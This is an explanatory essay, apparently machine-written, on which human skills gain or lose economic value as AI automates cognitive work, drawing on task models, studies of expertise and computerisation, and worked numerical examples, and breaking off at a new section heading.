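# Which Human Skills Gain Economic Value as AI Automates Cognitive Work

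## What makes a skill worth more when a machine takes over part of the work?

Machines changed the price of human skills long before computers. The Luddites, English textile artisans of the early nineteenth century, tried to destroy some of the machines that did their work. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on whether automation would leave Americans without jobs. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and the long-run record mostly supports that conclusion. The MIT labour economist David Autor pointed out in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that 41 percent of the American workforce farmed in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, yet the share of people in paid employment rose over the century. Individual trades fared very differently, though. The car ruined business for blacksmiths and stable hands, for example, while creating demand for roadside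 motels.

AI does cognitive work, meaning work that produces information, such as reports, contracts, software and advice. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, divide its recent history into chatbots, reasoning models and agents (systems that carry out a long task on their own), and date the wide use of agents at work to January 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report on an extreme case of adoption. By August, agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

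When a machine takes over part of the work, some human skills gain value and others lose it. What happens to a skill depends on whether cheap machine work raises or lowers demand for it, and on how many other people have it.

### Tasks, skills and expertise

Labour economists break work down into tasks, which are units of work that produce output. A skill is a person's ability to perform certain tasks, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The distinction matters because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 19,281 tasks in nearly 900 occupations, and Dominski and colleagues found even these tasks too broad. "Preparing a tax return", for instance, covers gathering the client's documents, computing the taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the result, talking to the client and authorizing the return. Even if software computes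 the income perfectly, somebody still has to talk to the client.

A machine substitutes for a skill if it does the same work, so that more machines make the skill worth less, and complements a skill if more machines make it worth more. Pay follows marginal output, which is what one more worker adds. People often blur the distinction between substitutes and complements by pointing out that a construction worker moves far more earth with a front-end loader than with a shovel. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, a blog post from a Washington think tank, objects that this is a fact about average output. If a loader is added to a site where ten people were digging by hand, earth moved per worker rises, but an eleventh person with a shovel adds almost nothing. The loader complements its driver and substitutes for the diggers.

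Economists use "expertise" to mean an ability that earns a premium because a task requires it and only some workers have it. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but the median guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380. Guards earn less because most adults could do their job right away. A scarce ability earns a premium only if people value what it achieves. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise*, gives card tricks as an example of an ability that is mostly worth nothing because its goal has little market value.

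Knowledge also differs in how easily a machine can supply it. Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and teach, such as tax rates or the street plan of a city. Practice-based knowledge, which economists also call tacit, comes from doing the work and is hard to put into words. An experienced accountant, for example, may sense that a client's figures are off before she can say why. Once a machine supplies codified knowledge to everybody, that knowledge is no longer scarce, however long people took to learn it. Autor's example is the London black cab driver, whose knowledge of the streets lost much of its value when navigation apps let other drivers find their way without it.

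### The task model

The usual account of how automation affects pay is the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed over a series of papers. The model ranks all the tasks in the economy, from those where machines have the greatest advantage over people to those where people have the greatest advantage over machines. Each task goes to whichever does it more cheaply, so machines do every task up to some cut-off and people do the rest. Quality matters only through its effect on cost. A mediocre machine can take over a task if it is nearly free, and a person can keep a task that a machine does well if the machine is expensive to run.

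Automation moves the cut-off, which affects wages in two opposite ways. People lose the tasks that machines now do, which lowers the demand for their work (the displacement effect). Those tasks also get cheaper, so the economy produces more and the tasks people still do become more valuable (the productivity effect).

Autor's 2024 lecture works through a simple version in which all workers are alike and every task carries the same weight. The wage is then

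W = s × (Y/L)

where s is the share of tasks that people do and Y/L is output per worker. If machines take over a further small slice d of all tasks, the wage changes by roughly

d × (ln c − 1/s)

where c is the cost of doing those tasks with people divided by the cost of doing them with machines. The logarithm is the productivity effect and 1/s is the displacement effect.

Suppose people do 60 percent of tasks and machines take over another 1 percent. If the machines are only 2 percent cheaper than the people they replace, wages fall by about 1.6 percent. If they are a hundred times cheaper, wages rise by about 2.9 percent. Wages stay the same if the machines are roughly 5.3 times cheaper. In this model, workers are hurt most by what economists call "so-so" technology, which is good enough to take over a task but saves too little money to make anyone much richer.

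The 5.3 depends heavily on the assumption that the stock of machines is fixed, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Autor and Thompson note that if the supply of machines could expand freely, all the benefits of automation would eventually reach workers. That conclusion comes from models in which some tasks always stay with people.

Skills can also gain value when new tasks appear. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees at Anthropic have taken up "meta-work", which includes monitoring AI agents and building tools to see what they are doing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the effect of new tasks a reinstatement effect, since labour regains some of what it lost to automation. In their model, this effect always raises both the demand for labour and labour's share of income. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, labour's share stays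 constant and wages grow in step with output per worker. But they concluded from industry data that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity growth slowed.

This version of the model has a single wage for everyone, so it can't be used to work out which skills are worth having. That requires a version in which workers differ.

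### Rising demand and short supply

A skill gains value when demand for it rises as machine work gets cheaper and when few people can supply it. It needs both.

Demand for a skill rises most directly when buyers need it alongside the machine, as a building firm needs drivers for its excavators. Much then depends on how much more of the finished product people want once it is cheaper. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours contrasts tax returns with taxi rides in *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* People don't file taxes more often when filing gets cheaper, but they took many more taxi rides once apps made them cheap and easy. Food has been more like tax returns over the long run, as households have spent a shrinking share of their income on it while farms became more productive. Health care, by contrast, has taken up a larger share of income as its technology has improved.

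That demand raises pay when the skill is in short supply. Autor cites a study by Hsieh and Moretti of American estate agents, who earn a percentage of each sale. When house prices rose, so many new agents entered the field that average earnings did not rise. Restaurant service will probably follow the same pattern. 80,000 Hours expects demand for human servers to hold up as people get richer and eat out more, but newcomers can learn the job fairly quickly, so the number of servers should grow without their pay rising much.

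This is why the common advice to learn whatever AI cannot do is incomplete. A worker who is superb with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator has, in a sense, a skill that no excavator has. His wages fall anyway because buyers want holes rather than shovelling. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a tailor who makes bespoke Neapolitan suits. AI cannot easily copy his work, but cheaper AI gives nobody a new reason to hire a tailor, so his skill may keep its relative value without gaining any.

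Autor's own argument supports a slightly kinder view of the tailor.

When automation makes people richer, they also spend more on things that have little to do with the technology, such as restaurant meals, haircuts and personal fitness. They could easily spend more on handmade suits too. If so, tailors gain from their customers' higher incomes, and they keep that gain only because tailoring takes years to learn.

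Electricians who specialise in data centres will probably become more valuable, because AI depends on data centres and the trade is slow to learn. 80,000 Hours reports that electricians in Virginia, which has many data centres, earn 37 percent more than the national average. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because the figure compares pay between places, not before and after construction began.

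A job can survive even when AI can do much of it. Economists define an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Dominski and colleagues, who built one such measure, stress that exposure alone does not show whether AI displaces workers or complements them. A worker who loses some tasks may spend more time on the others.

### Eight hours of drafting and two of checking

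An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose a report takes eight hours to draft and two to check. Reports are a realistic choice because Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index that documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations with Claude, at 20 percent. Now suppose AI takes over the drafting at almost no cost, people still do the checking, and the price of a report falls. The effect on human work depends on how many more reports customers buy.

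| Reports bought, for each one before | Hours of checking (2 before) | Total human hours (10 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |

If sales triple, demand for checking also triples, but total human work still falls from ten hours to six. Sales have to grow fivefold before people work as many hours as they did. If the report is like a tax return and sales do not grow, the checker has the same amount of work as before and the drafter has none.

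American banks went through something like the fivefold case. The number of cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, and the number of tellers in a typical branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Deregulation contributed too, by letting banks open more branches. Teller employment went from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, and tellers spent more of their time selling and dealing with customers. 80,000 Hours notes that online banking later reduced the number of tellers.

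The table shows hours but not pay, which depends on who can do the checking. Suppose every hour of work cost $50 before AI, and a report cost $500, including $100 for checking. If drafting becomes free and checkers still cost $50 an hour, a report costs $100, and customers want three at that price.

If everyone who used to draft can also check, workers with ten hours of labour to offer now compete for six hours of work. The price of checking does not rise, and may well fall, even though checking is in much greater demand than before.

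Suppose only a few people can check, and they still have only two hours between them, so only one report can reach the market. Customers are still willing to pay $500 for it, so they bid the price back up to $500. All of that goes to the checkers, who earn $250 an hour. Human work has fallen from ten hours to two, while hourly pay for the remaining skill has risen fivefold. If training raises the supply to four hours, customers get two reports, and checkers earn between $50 and $250 an hour.

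A skill's price and the number of jobs that use it can move in opposite directions, because the scarcity that raises the price also holds down the number of jobs. Autor and Thompson make the same point about whole occupations. If automation takes over a quarter of an occupation's tasks and those are the easy ones, the remaining work is more expert on average and fewer people qualify for it, so pay tends to rise while employment stays flat or falls. If they are the hard ones, outsiders can enter the occupation, so employment tends to rise while pay stays flat or falls.

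All of this assumes that people keep doing the checking. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) highlights a company from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. In the invented example, if AI reduced the human part of checking from two hours to twelve minutes per report, three reports would need thirty-six minutes of human work in total, and sales would have to grow fiftyfold to restore the original ten hours.

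## Which skills gained value when computers spread?

Computers were the last machines before AI to take over cognitive work on a large scale, and economists have decades of wage data and job descriptions from that period. From the 1970s on, computers did more of the calculating, filing and record-keeping in American offices. Firms that bought them also hired more graduates, a pattern economists called "skill-biased technical change". *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argues that this phrase names the correlation without explaining what computers do that makes graduates more useful.

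### Tasks that people could write as rules

In "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do routine tasks. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules programmed in advance, whether or not people find it dull or easy. Reconciling a bank statement is an example. Driving through city traffic didn't qualify in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules, although most adults manage it without much thought. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell", and compared computers to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving loom program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Computers were vastly faster than the loom, but they too did only what their instructions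 specified.

In their model, output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, C is computers, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Computers and routine labour sit in the same bracket, so they are perfect substitutes. An hour of routine work therefore can't cost more than the computing that would replace it, and the routine wage falls as fast as the price of computers. Non-routine workers gain, because they have more routine work to build on. A lawyer does better research, for example, when a database search turns up every relevant case. For each 1 percent fall in the price of computers, the non-routine wage rises by 1/β percent relative to the routine wage, which is 2 percent if β is one half.

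To test the model, Autor and his co-authors used government examiners' ratings of the tasks in more than 12,000 occupations. They ranked jobs against the 1960 distribution of tasks. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job moved up 11.5 percentiles in non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing people, and 6.8 percentiles in non-routine analytic tasks, such as quantitative reasoning. It moved down 8.7 percentiles in routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 in routine manual ones.

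The timing suggests that computers were responsible. The shift was concentrated in industries that computerized quickly, and even there it was negligible in the 1960s. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, though this explained only about a tenth of the differences in adoption. Autor and colleagues estimated that changes in tasks could account for 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that contribution came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name.

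Many routine office and factory jobs were in the middle of the pay scale. As they disappeared, employment polarized. Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025) describes the pattern as a barbell, with growth at the top and bottom of the wage distribution. Much of the work at the bottom was non-routine manual work, such as cleaning, which computers neither replaced nor made much more productive. Most adults can do this work, which is probably why growth in these jobs didn't make the skill expensive.

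Polarization was strongest from 2000 to 2010, continued more weakly until 2016 and then stopped, according to research by David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024). In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), they found that low-paid and middle-paid employment had both declined, while highly paid employment had grown.

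The routine-task theory also didn't fully explain pay. Employment in occupations full of routine tasks shrank, but wages in those occupations didn't consistently fall. They should have kept falling if cheap computers were lowering the wage for routine tasks.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor returned to this puzzle with Neil Thompson in the paper where they compared crossing guards with air traffic controllers. They start with two occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers.

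| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over the easier parts of bookkeepers' work, such as recording transactions, and left the problem-solving, which takes specialised knowledge. Fewer people were then qualified for the job, so bookkeepers' pay rose and their numbers fell. Stock clerks lost some of their hardest tasks, such as computing prices and checking goods against specifications, and kept counting, weighing and shelving. More people were qualified to do that work, so stock clerks' pay fell and their numbers rose.

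This explanation holds only if employers can't easily divide a job's tasks among different workers. In the ordinary task model, each task goes to whoever does it most cheaply, regardless of job. Autor and Thompson instead assume that each worker must do everything in the job that a machine doesn't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can hold the job. They give the example of highly paid professionals, who still file their own expense claims because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. Autor and Thompson also put all expertise on a single scale, so that an expert can do any easier task but a novice can't do a harder one. This is a big simplification, since many good surgeons would be bad bookkeepers.

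To go beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson measured how expert each task is from the words in its official description. Specialists invent words for things they discuss often and outsiders rarely do, so unusual words are a sign of expert work. But not every rare word is specialized. "Pernicious" turns up in law, medicine and journalism, whereas "elasticity" mostly turns up in economics. Autor and Thompson therefore used an index, originally for educators, that combines how often a word appears with how widely it is spread across subjects. On this index "color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" almost a thousand times less common. They averaged the scores of the words in each task, reversed the scale so that higher scores meant more expert work, and then averaged the tasks in each occupation.

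The measure works badly for executives, whose official task descriptions include phrases as vague as "improve efficiency", but it works much better across all occupations. One additional standard deviation of expertise was associated with wages about 18 percent (16 log points) higher in 1980 and about 36 percent (31 log points) higher in 2018.

Autor and Thompson also had to work out which tasks each occupation had gained and lost. The government's job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 come from different databases, which rarely use the same words for the same task, so they used an OpenAI model to turn each description into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. If a task from one year was close enough to a task from the other, they treated it as retained. They chose the threshold by checking 600 matches by hand. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained that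 of entering data into computer systems. Someone could reasonably call that one task with new equipment, so the method may overstate how much jobs changed.

Across 303 occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise predicted 18 percent higher wages, but a rise of just a tenth of a standard deviation predicted about 5 percent fewer jobs. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations with 10 percent more tasks tended to have about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more jobs.

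These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. So Autor and Thompson ran a second test using only each job's tasks in 1977. They calculated how much more or less expert each job would become if it lost all its routine tasks. This was a reasonable test because 66 percent of the tasks that disappeared by 2018 were routine, compared with 17 percent of the new ones. Wages rose in jobs predicted to become more expert and fell in those predicted to become less expert. The employment result is weaker, because it is statistically significant only if they leave out four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators.

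The expertise effect looks real, but change in expertise on its own accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in wage growth between occupations. Average real pay rose by about a quarter over the period, going by Autor and Thompson's figures, so the bookkeepers' 39 percent rise was a gain of only around 10 percent relative to other workers. Stock clerks fell about 30 percent behind. Autor and Thompson also could not separate higher pay for the same people from a change in who held the jobs. If the least skilled bookkeepers left, average pay would go up even if nobody got a raise.

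Autor and Thompson note in a footnote that the number of bookkeepers may instead have fallen because businesses only want so much bookkeeping and each clerk can now do more of it. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that demand for an occupation's output is always elastic. But demand for bookkeeping could easily be as fixed as demand for tax returns. People who train as bookkeepers should find work fairly easily if a shortage of qualified people was holding employment down, but they will mostly be competing for the remaining jobs if demand is saturated.

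### Working with people and making decisions

Knowing that the remaining work is expert doesn't tell anyone what to learn. Deming, an economist at Harvard, has studied two candidates.

The first is social skill. Deming (2015), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that since 1980 employment and wages had grown most strongly in jobs that require high cognitive and social skill. Jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social skill had lost employment. Analytical skill alone was therefore not enough, although the routine-task theory predicts that computers make analytical work more valuable.

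Deming's explanation is that social skill helps workers trade tasks with each other. Suppose two analysts are equally able overall, but one is better at building models and the other at writing. They will produce more if each does what they are better at, unless they spend so long in meetings arranging the trade that they lose the gain. Social skill reduces the time this takes. It is worth more in non-routine jobs, where tasks are more varied and people differ more in how well they do each one.

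He tested this on the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which follows the same Americans through their careers. People with better social skills earned more even after he controlled for cognitive skill, education, occupation and industry, which makes it less likely that social skill is just a proxy for intelligence. The return to social skills was higher in non-routine jobs.

Deming also thought computers were unlikely to replace social skill because they were bad at conversation. He pointed to their repeated failure at the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human. That argument is out of date. His argument about trading tasks still holds wherever people work in teams, but it gets weaker if AI agents replace the colleagues a worker would trade with.

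Deming's second candidate is decision-making. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (2021), he searched job adverts for terms such as "problem-solving", "judgment" and "prioritizing". He estimated that 6 percent of American jobs required decision-making in 1960 and 34 percent in 2018, with nearly half of the increase since 2007. Most of the change happened within occupations, and excluding managers made little difference.

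Some of this could be fashion in how employers write adverts. The data also come from three newspapers up to 2000 and a job-advert database from 2007, so comparisons across the gap need some caution. The evidence from pay is harder to dismiss. Managers and people in related occupations received 15 percent of all wages in 1960 and 32 percent by the end of the period. Full-time workers used to earn the most in their late thirties and now do so in their mid-fifties. The growth of decision-intensive occupations explains nearly half of that shift since 1980 and nearly all of it since 2000.

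Deming connects the two facts by treating a decision as a prediction about which action will work best. A salesperson guesses which pitch will persuade a particular buyer, and her guesses improve as she sees more buyers. Workers in varied jobs keep improving this way for decades, and their pay keeps rising, while workers in routine jobs soon stop learning because they have little to predict.

### The bank tellers' reprieve

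Bank tellers, the standard example of workers who survived automation, are an odd fit for the routine-task theory. Autor and Thompson had to leave them out of their second test because every task in the tellers' 1977 job description counted as routine, so removing the routine tasks would have left nothing to measure.

The number of tellers still grew between 1980 and 2010, partly because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more. The growth ended when banks stopped adding branches. According to the Richmond Fed (2025), the number of American branches rose sharply to a peak of more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that teller employment will drop by another 13 percent, or 44,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, which implies about 340,000 tellers in 2025, down from about 550,000 in 2010.

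Cash machines took over only part of the work done in a bank branch, whereas online banking gave customers much less reason to visit. A teller's skill at dealing with customers complemented cash machines but was of little use once customers could bank online. That skill was also never very scarce. Tellers typically need a high-school diploma and learn the rest on the job, and their median pay was $43,030 in May 2025. So even the good years for tellers mainly show that jobs can survive automation, and offer little evidence about which skills gain value.

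### New jobs and the supply of graduates

Many of the skills that gained value belonged to jobs that hadn't existed before. In a 2026 paper, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller used census records, including the job titles that people wrote in themselves, to identify "new work". MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* summarises their results. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of American workers were in jobs introduced since 1970. They earned more than similar workers in older occupations, but the premium faded as the jobs aged and more people learned to do them. The premium was four times larger for new work that came from technology than for new work, such as conference planning, that came from changes in tastes, incomes and demographics.

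These gains went disproportionately to people under 30 and people with more education, who were the most likely to hold new jobs. In 1950, a large share of new work was in production and clerical jobs. New work for people without a degree is now more often in health and personal services, which tend to pay less and require less specialised skill.

*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2026 paper, describes the same fading for whole technologies. Skilled workers learn a new technology faster, so it raises their pay at first, but as it ages and becomes standardized, other workers can use it too. The college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn, therefore depends on whether new technologies arrive faster than old ones become standard. The pace of new technology picked up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s, which raises the college premium by 32 percent in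 the paper's model.

Supply matters just as much. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, explains the college premium as the outcome of a race. Technology raises demand for educated workers while schools and colleges raise the supply. His model implies that

ln(graduate wage / non-graduate wage) = (1/σ) × (D − ln(graduates / non-graduates))

where D is demand for graduates and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. If supply grows as fast as demand, the premium stays the same.

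In the early twentieth century, offices and factories wanted more educated workers, but high schools spread so quickly from about 1910 that the wage premium for finishing one fell until 1960. Average schooling rose by almost 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade for those born between 1951 and 1993. Katz attributes three-quarters of the change in the college premium after 1980, compared with the previous four decades, to slower growth in the supply of graduates and one quarter to faster growth in demand for them. The high college premium of the computer age therefore owed more to a shortage of graduates than to new demand from computers.

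The race has described recent decades less well. Rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. Katz's model predicted that the college premium would keep rising, but it has been flat since 2015. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025* (2025) goes further, arguing that the premium has barely risen since 2000, contrary to the theory's prediction. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* suggests that employers have found it easier to substitute other workers for graduates. It rules out a surge of graduates as the cause, because supply put about as much downward pressure on the premium in the 1980s, when it was rising, as in the 2010s, when it wasn't. The premium shrank by about 8 percent between 2022 and 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *The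 College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026).

### From rules to examples

The computers behind these changes needed programmed instructions, so they could only take over tasks that somebody understood well enough to write down. Autor, Levy and Murnane noted in 2003 that software that recognises patterns, such as neural networks, had played little part in the computer revolution.

AI works from examples. Katz says machine learning can infer the instructions, so it can do tasks for which no instructions exist, such as writing emails or analysing data. The 2003 paper gave reading the handwriting on a cheque and driving in city traffic as examples of non-routine tasks, and machines now do both. "Non-routine" is therefore no longer a useful label for work that is safe from machines, and some economists now think that whether a task is safe depends on whether its results are easy to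 measure.

Autor and Thompson's argument carries over to AI better because it doesn't depend on how the machine learned the task. They say that nothing in their model is specific to computers. But AI may automate different parts of each job than computers did. Bookkeepers did well because computers automated the easy tasks but couldn't solve the remaining problems. If AI can solve those problems too, and people still have to collect the receipts and chase the missing invoices, bookkeepers could end up like the stock clerks.

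The same goes for experience. Deming pointed out in 2021 that machine learning makes predictions from past cases, which is what he thinks experienced workers are paid to do. He thought its impact could be larger in the occupations where experience had mattered most.

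## When does automating part of a job raise pay for the rest?

Bookkeepers' pay rose after computers took over the easy parts of their job. Autor and Thompson attribute the rise to a shortage of people who could do what remained. The rest of a job can also gain value because someone with fewer tasks can spend longer on each of them and do them better.

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this was only one possibility. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it. The outcome depends largely on how the tasks in a job fit together.

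### Three tasks in six hours

In many kinds of work, one badly done step spoils all the others. In a 1993 theory of production, the economist Michael Kremer therefore multiplied the qualities of the steps together instead of adding them up. He named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Avi Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks machines don't do.

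Suppose a worker has six hours to divide among the three tasks in her job, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is the product of the three qualities, so she does best by giving each task two hours, which produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Then a machine takes over one task and does it at quality 2, as well as she did.

| Tasks done by machines | Her hours on each remaining task | Output |
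|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 |
| 3 | none left | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

The first machine more than doubles output, although it is no better than she was, because she now has three hours for each of the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If the machine's quality is θ, output is 9θ, which is more than 8 as long as θ is above 8/9, so a machine slightly less than half as good as the worker can still raise output.

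The economist Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, work through the general case. If she has h hours for n tasks, produces a units of quality per hour, and loses k tasks to machines, output rises when

θ > (a × h/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first bracket is the quality she used to achieve. The second factor, which is always below 1, shows how much worse than her the machine can be. In the example, the formula gives 2 × (2/3)² = 8/9.

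The table also shows why the tasks shouldn't be judged separately. The same machine adds 10 units of output when it takes over the first task and 6 when it takes over the second, but subtracts 16 when it takes over the third. She then has nothing left to do, and output is back to 8, though the employer no longer pays a wage.

These calculations assume that quality grows in proportion to time, which is optimistic. A third hour spent proofreading a two-page letter adds very little. If quality grew with the square root of the hours, the first machine would raise output by 50 percent instead of 125 percent. If extra time didn't improve the work at all, output would stay at 8 and she would have two idle hours. So the focus mechanism matters most for work that people now rush and could do much better with more time.

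*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some evidence that people put more effort into one task when a machine takes over another. It studied supermarket cashiers, who both scan the shopping and collect the payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments, which suggests that effort on one task came at the expense of the other. The researchers then rotated cashiers between the usual job and a redesigned one, and the results supported the prediction. The study measured effort and productivity, and doesn't show that anyone's pay rose. Pay probably wouldn't have risen, because cashiers are easy to replace.

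### Exposure scores and sudden adoption

An exposure score would rate the three-task job at one third, since a machine can do one of its three tasks. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, because they add up tasks as if the worker did nothing with the time she saved. People often read the score as a forecast that a third of the work will disappear, and by this argument that forecast can be too high.

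This seems right about the job but less clearly right about the number of jobs. In the example, each worker produces 18 instead of 8. If customers want two and a quarter times as much output, everybody keeps their job. If they want no more than before, the employer needs only four of every nine workers, a 56 percent cut, and the exposure score of one third would understate the job losses. This is why Imas and his co-author make demand central.

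The model also predicts that employers will adopt machines several at a time rather than one by one. Suppose each unit of output sells for $1 and each machine costs $20 to rent. At a machine quality of 2.8, the employer is left with $8 using no machines, $5.20 after rent using one, and about $7 using two, so it does best with none. At a quality of 2.9, one machine still leaves only $6.10, but two leave about $10.50, so this slight improvement takes the employer straight from no machines to two. Because the qualities multiply, a second good machine is worth more once the first is in place.

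For workers, this means a long period in which better AI changes nothing about their job is weak evidence that it never will.

### Who gets the gain

A worker gets most of the gain from extra output only if few people can do the remaining tasks and rival employers with the same machines bid for her, as with the scarce checkers who earned $250 an hour. Otherwise the employer keeps the gain, or passes it on to customers if competition forces prices down. Whoever rents out the machines may also take a share.

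Her position also changes once the employer can replace her entirely with machines. Suppose machines can do all three tasks and the employer already uses two. The most it would pay her is what she and two machines produce together, minus what three machines produce alone, plus the rent on the third machine, which the table leaves out.

| Machine quality | Worker and two machines | Three machines | What she adds |
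|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

Her contribution doubles as the machines improve from 2 to 4, then falls to zero by 6, when a machine does each task as well as she could if she gave it her whole day. Gans similarly argues, without numbers, that a worker may contribute more even while her employer's alternative to her gets better. A reader commenting on Imas's post draws on this to warn white-collar workers against complacency, since they may become steadily more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable. A rising wage for the last human task in a job is therefore poor evidence that people will keep doing that task.

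Imas and his co-author add that employers try hardest to automate the last task in a job that still needs a person. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. The employer must keep paying the salary if nineteen other tasks still need a person, but saves the whole salary if that task is the only one left. Imas and his co-author therefore worry more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks, a job with very few core tasks, than about management consultants, who have at least seven or eight.

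Having many different tasks helps protect a consultant's job if automating each task requires its own investment, as it did with most earlier machines. But an AI agent that can do the research can often do the data analysis and the slides as well, so a job with eight tasks may be much closer to a job with two in its exposure to automation than it looks.

### Steps next to each other

Much of the cost of using AI comes from checking what it produces, and that cost doesn't rise in step with the number of tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. She can let AI do the three middle steps in a row and check only the report. They call this an AI chain. The average human time it takes is

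t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to request and check the final output once, and each q is the chance that AI gets one of the steps right. If any step fails, she has to try again.

Suppose t is one hour and AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If AI does the analysis and the report, she spends about 74 minutes on average. If it also fetches the data, she spends about 82. Handing over the data adds only about eight minutes, so it's worth doing even if she could fetch the data herself in ten. But if she were deciding about the data step alone, and requesting and checking it took fifteen minutes, she would fetch the data herself.

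This departs from the ordinary task model, in which each task goes to whoever does it more cheaply. AI can take over a step that a person does better, simply because AI already does the steps on either side. Reliability matters a lot, because if AI got each step right only half the time, adding the data to the chain would take her another four hours.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining official task lists, ratings of AI exposure and Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to follow one another in the work. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, workers give fewer of those steps to AI when they are scattered. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do them where it also does the neighbouring steps. This last finding is the most persuasive because it compares similar steps.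 However, the order of steps in each occupation came from a GPT model, not from observing people at work.

Their model makes the optimistic assumption that the data scientist can check the report just as quickly when she has never seen the data behind it, and still catch every mistake. If that is wrong, long chains are less attractive than the model suggests, and knowing the data keeps some of its value.

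How well a skill keeps its value depends on where it falls in the workflow as well as how difficult it is. Lecturers do their research, slides and examples in one block of preparation, which AI can take over with one check at the end. Tutors do similar work between a student's questions, so they gain less from handing any single piece to AI. A tutor's ability to improvise a good example should therefore keep its value longer than a lecturer's ability to prepare one, at least until AI can do all of tutoring.

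### Employers can redraw the job

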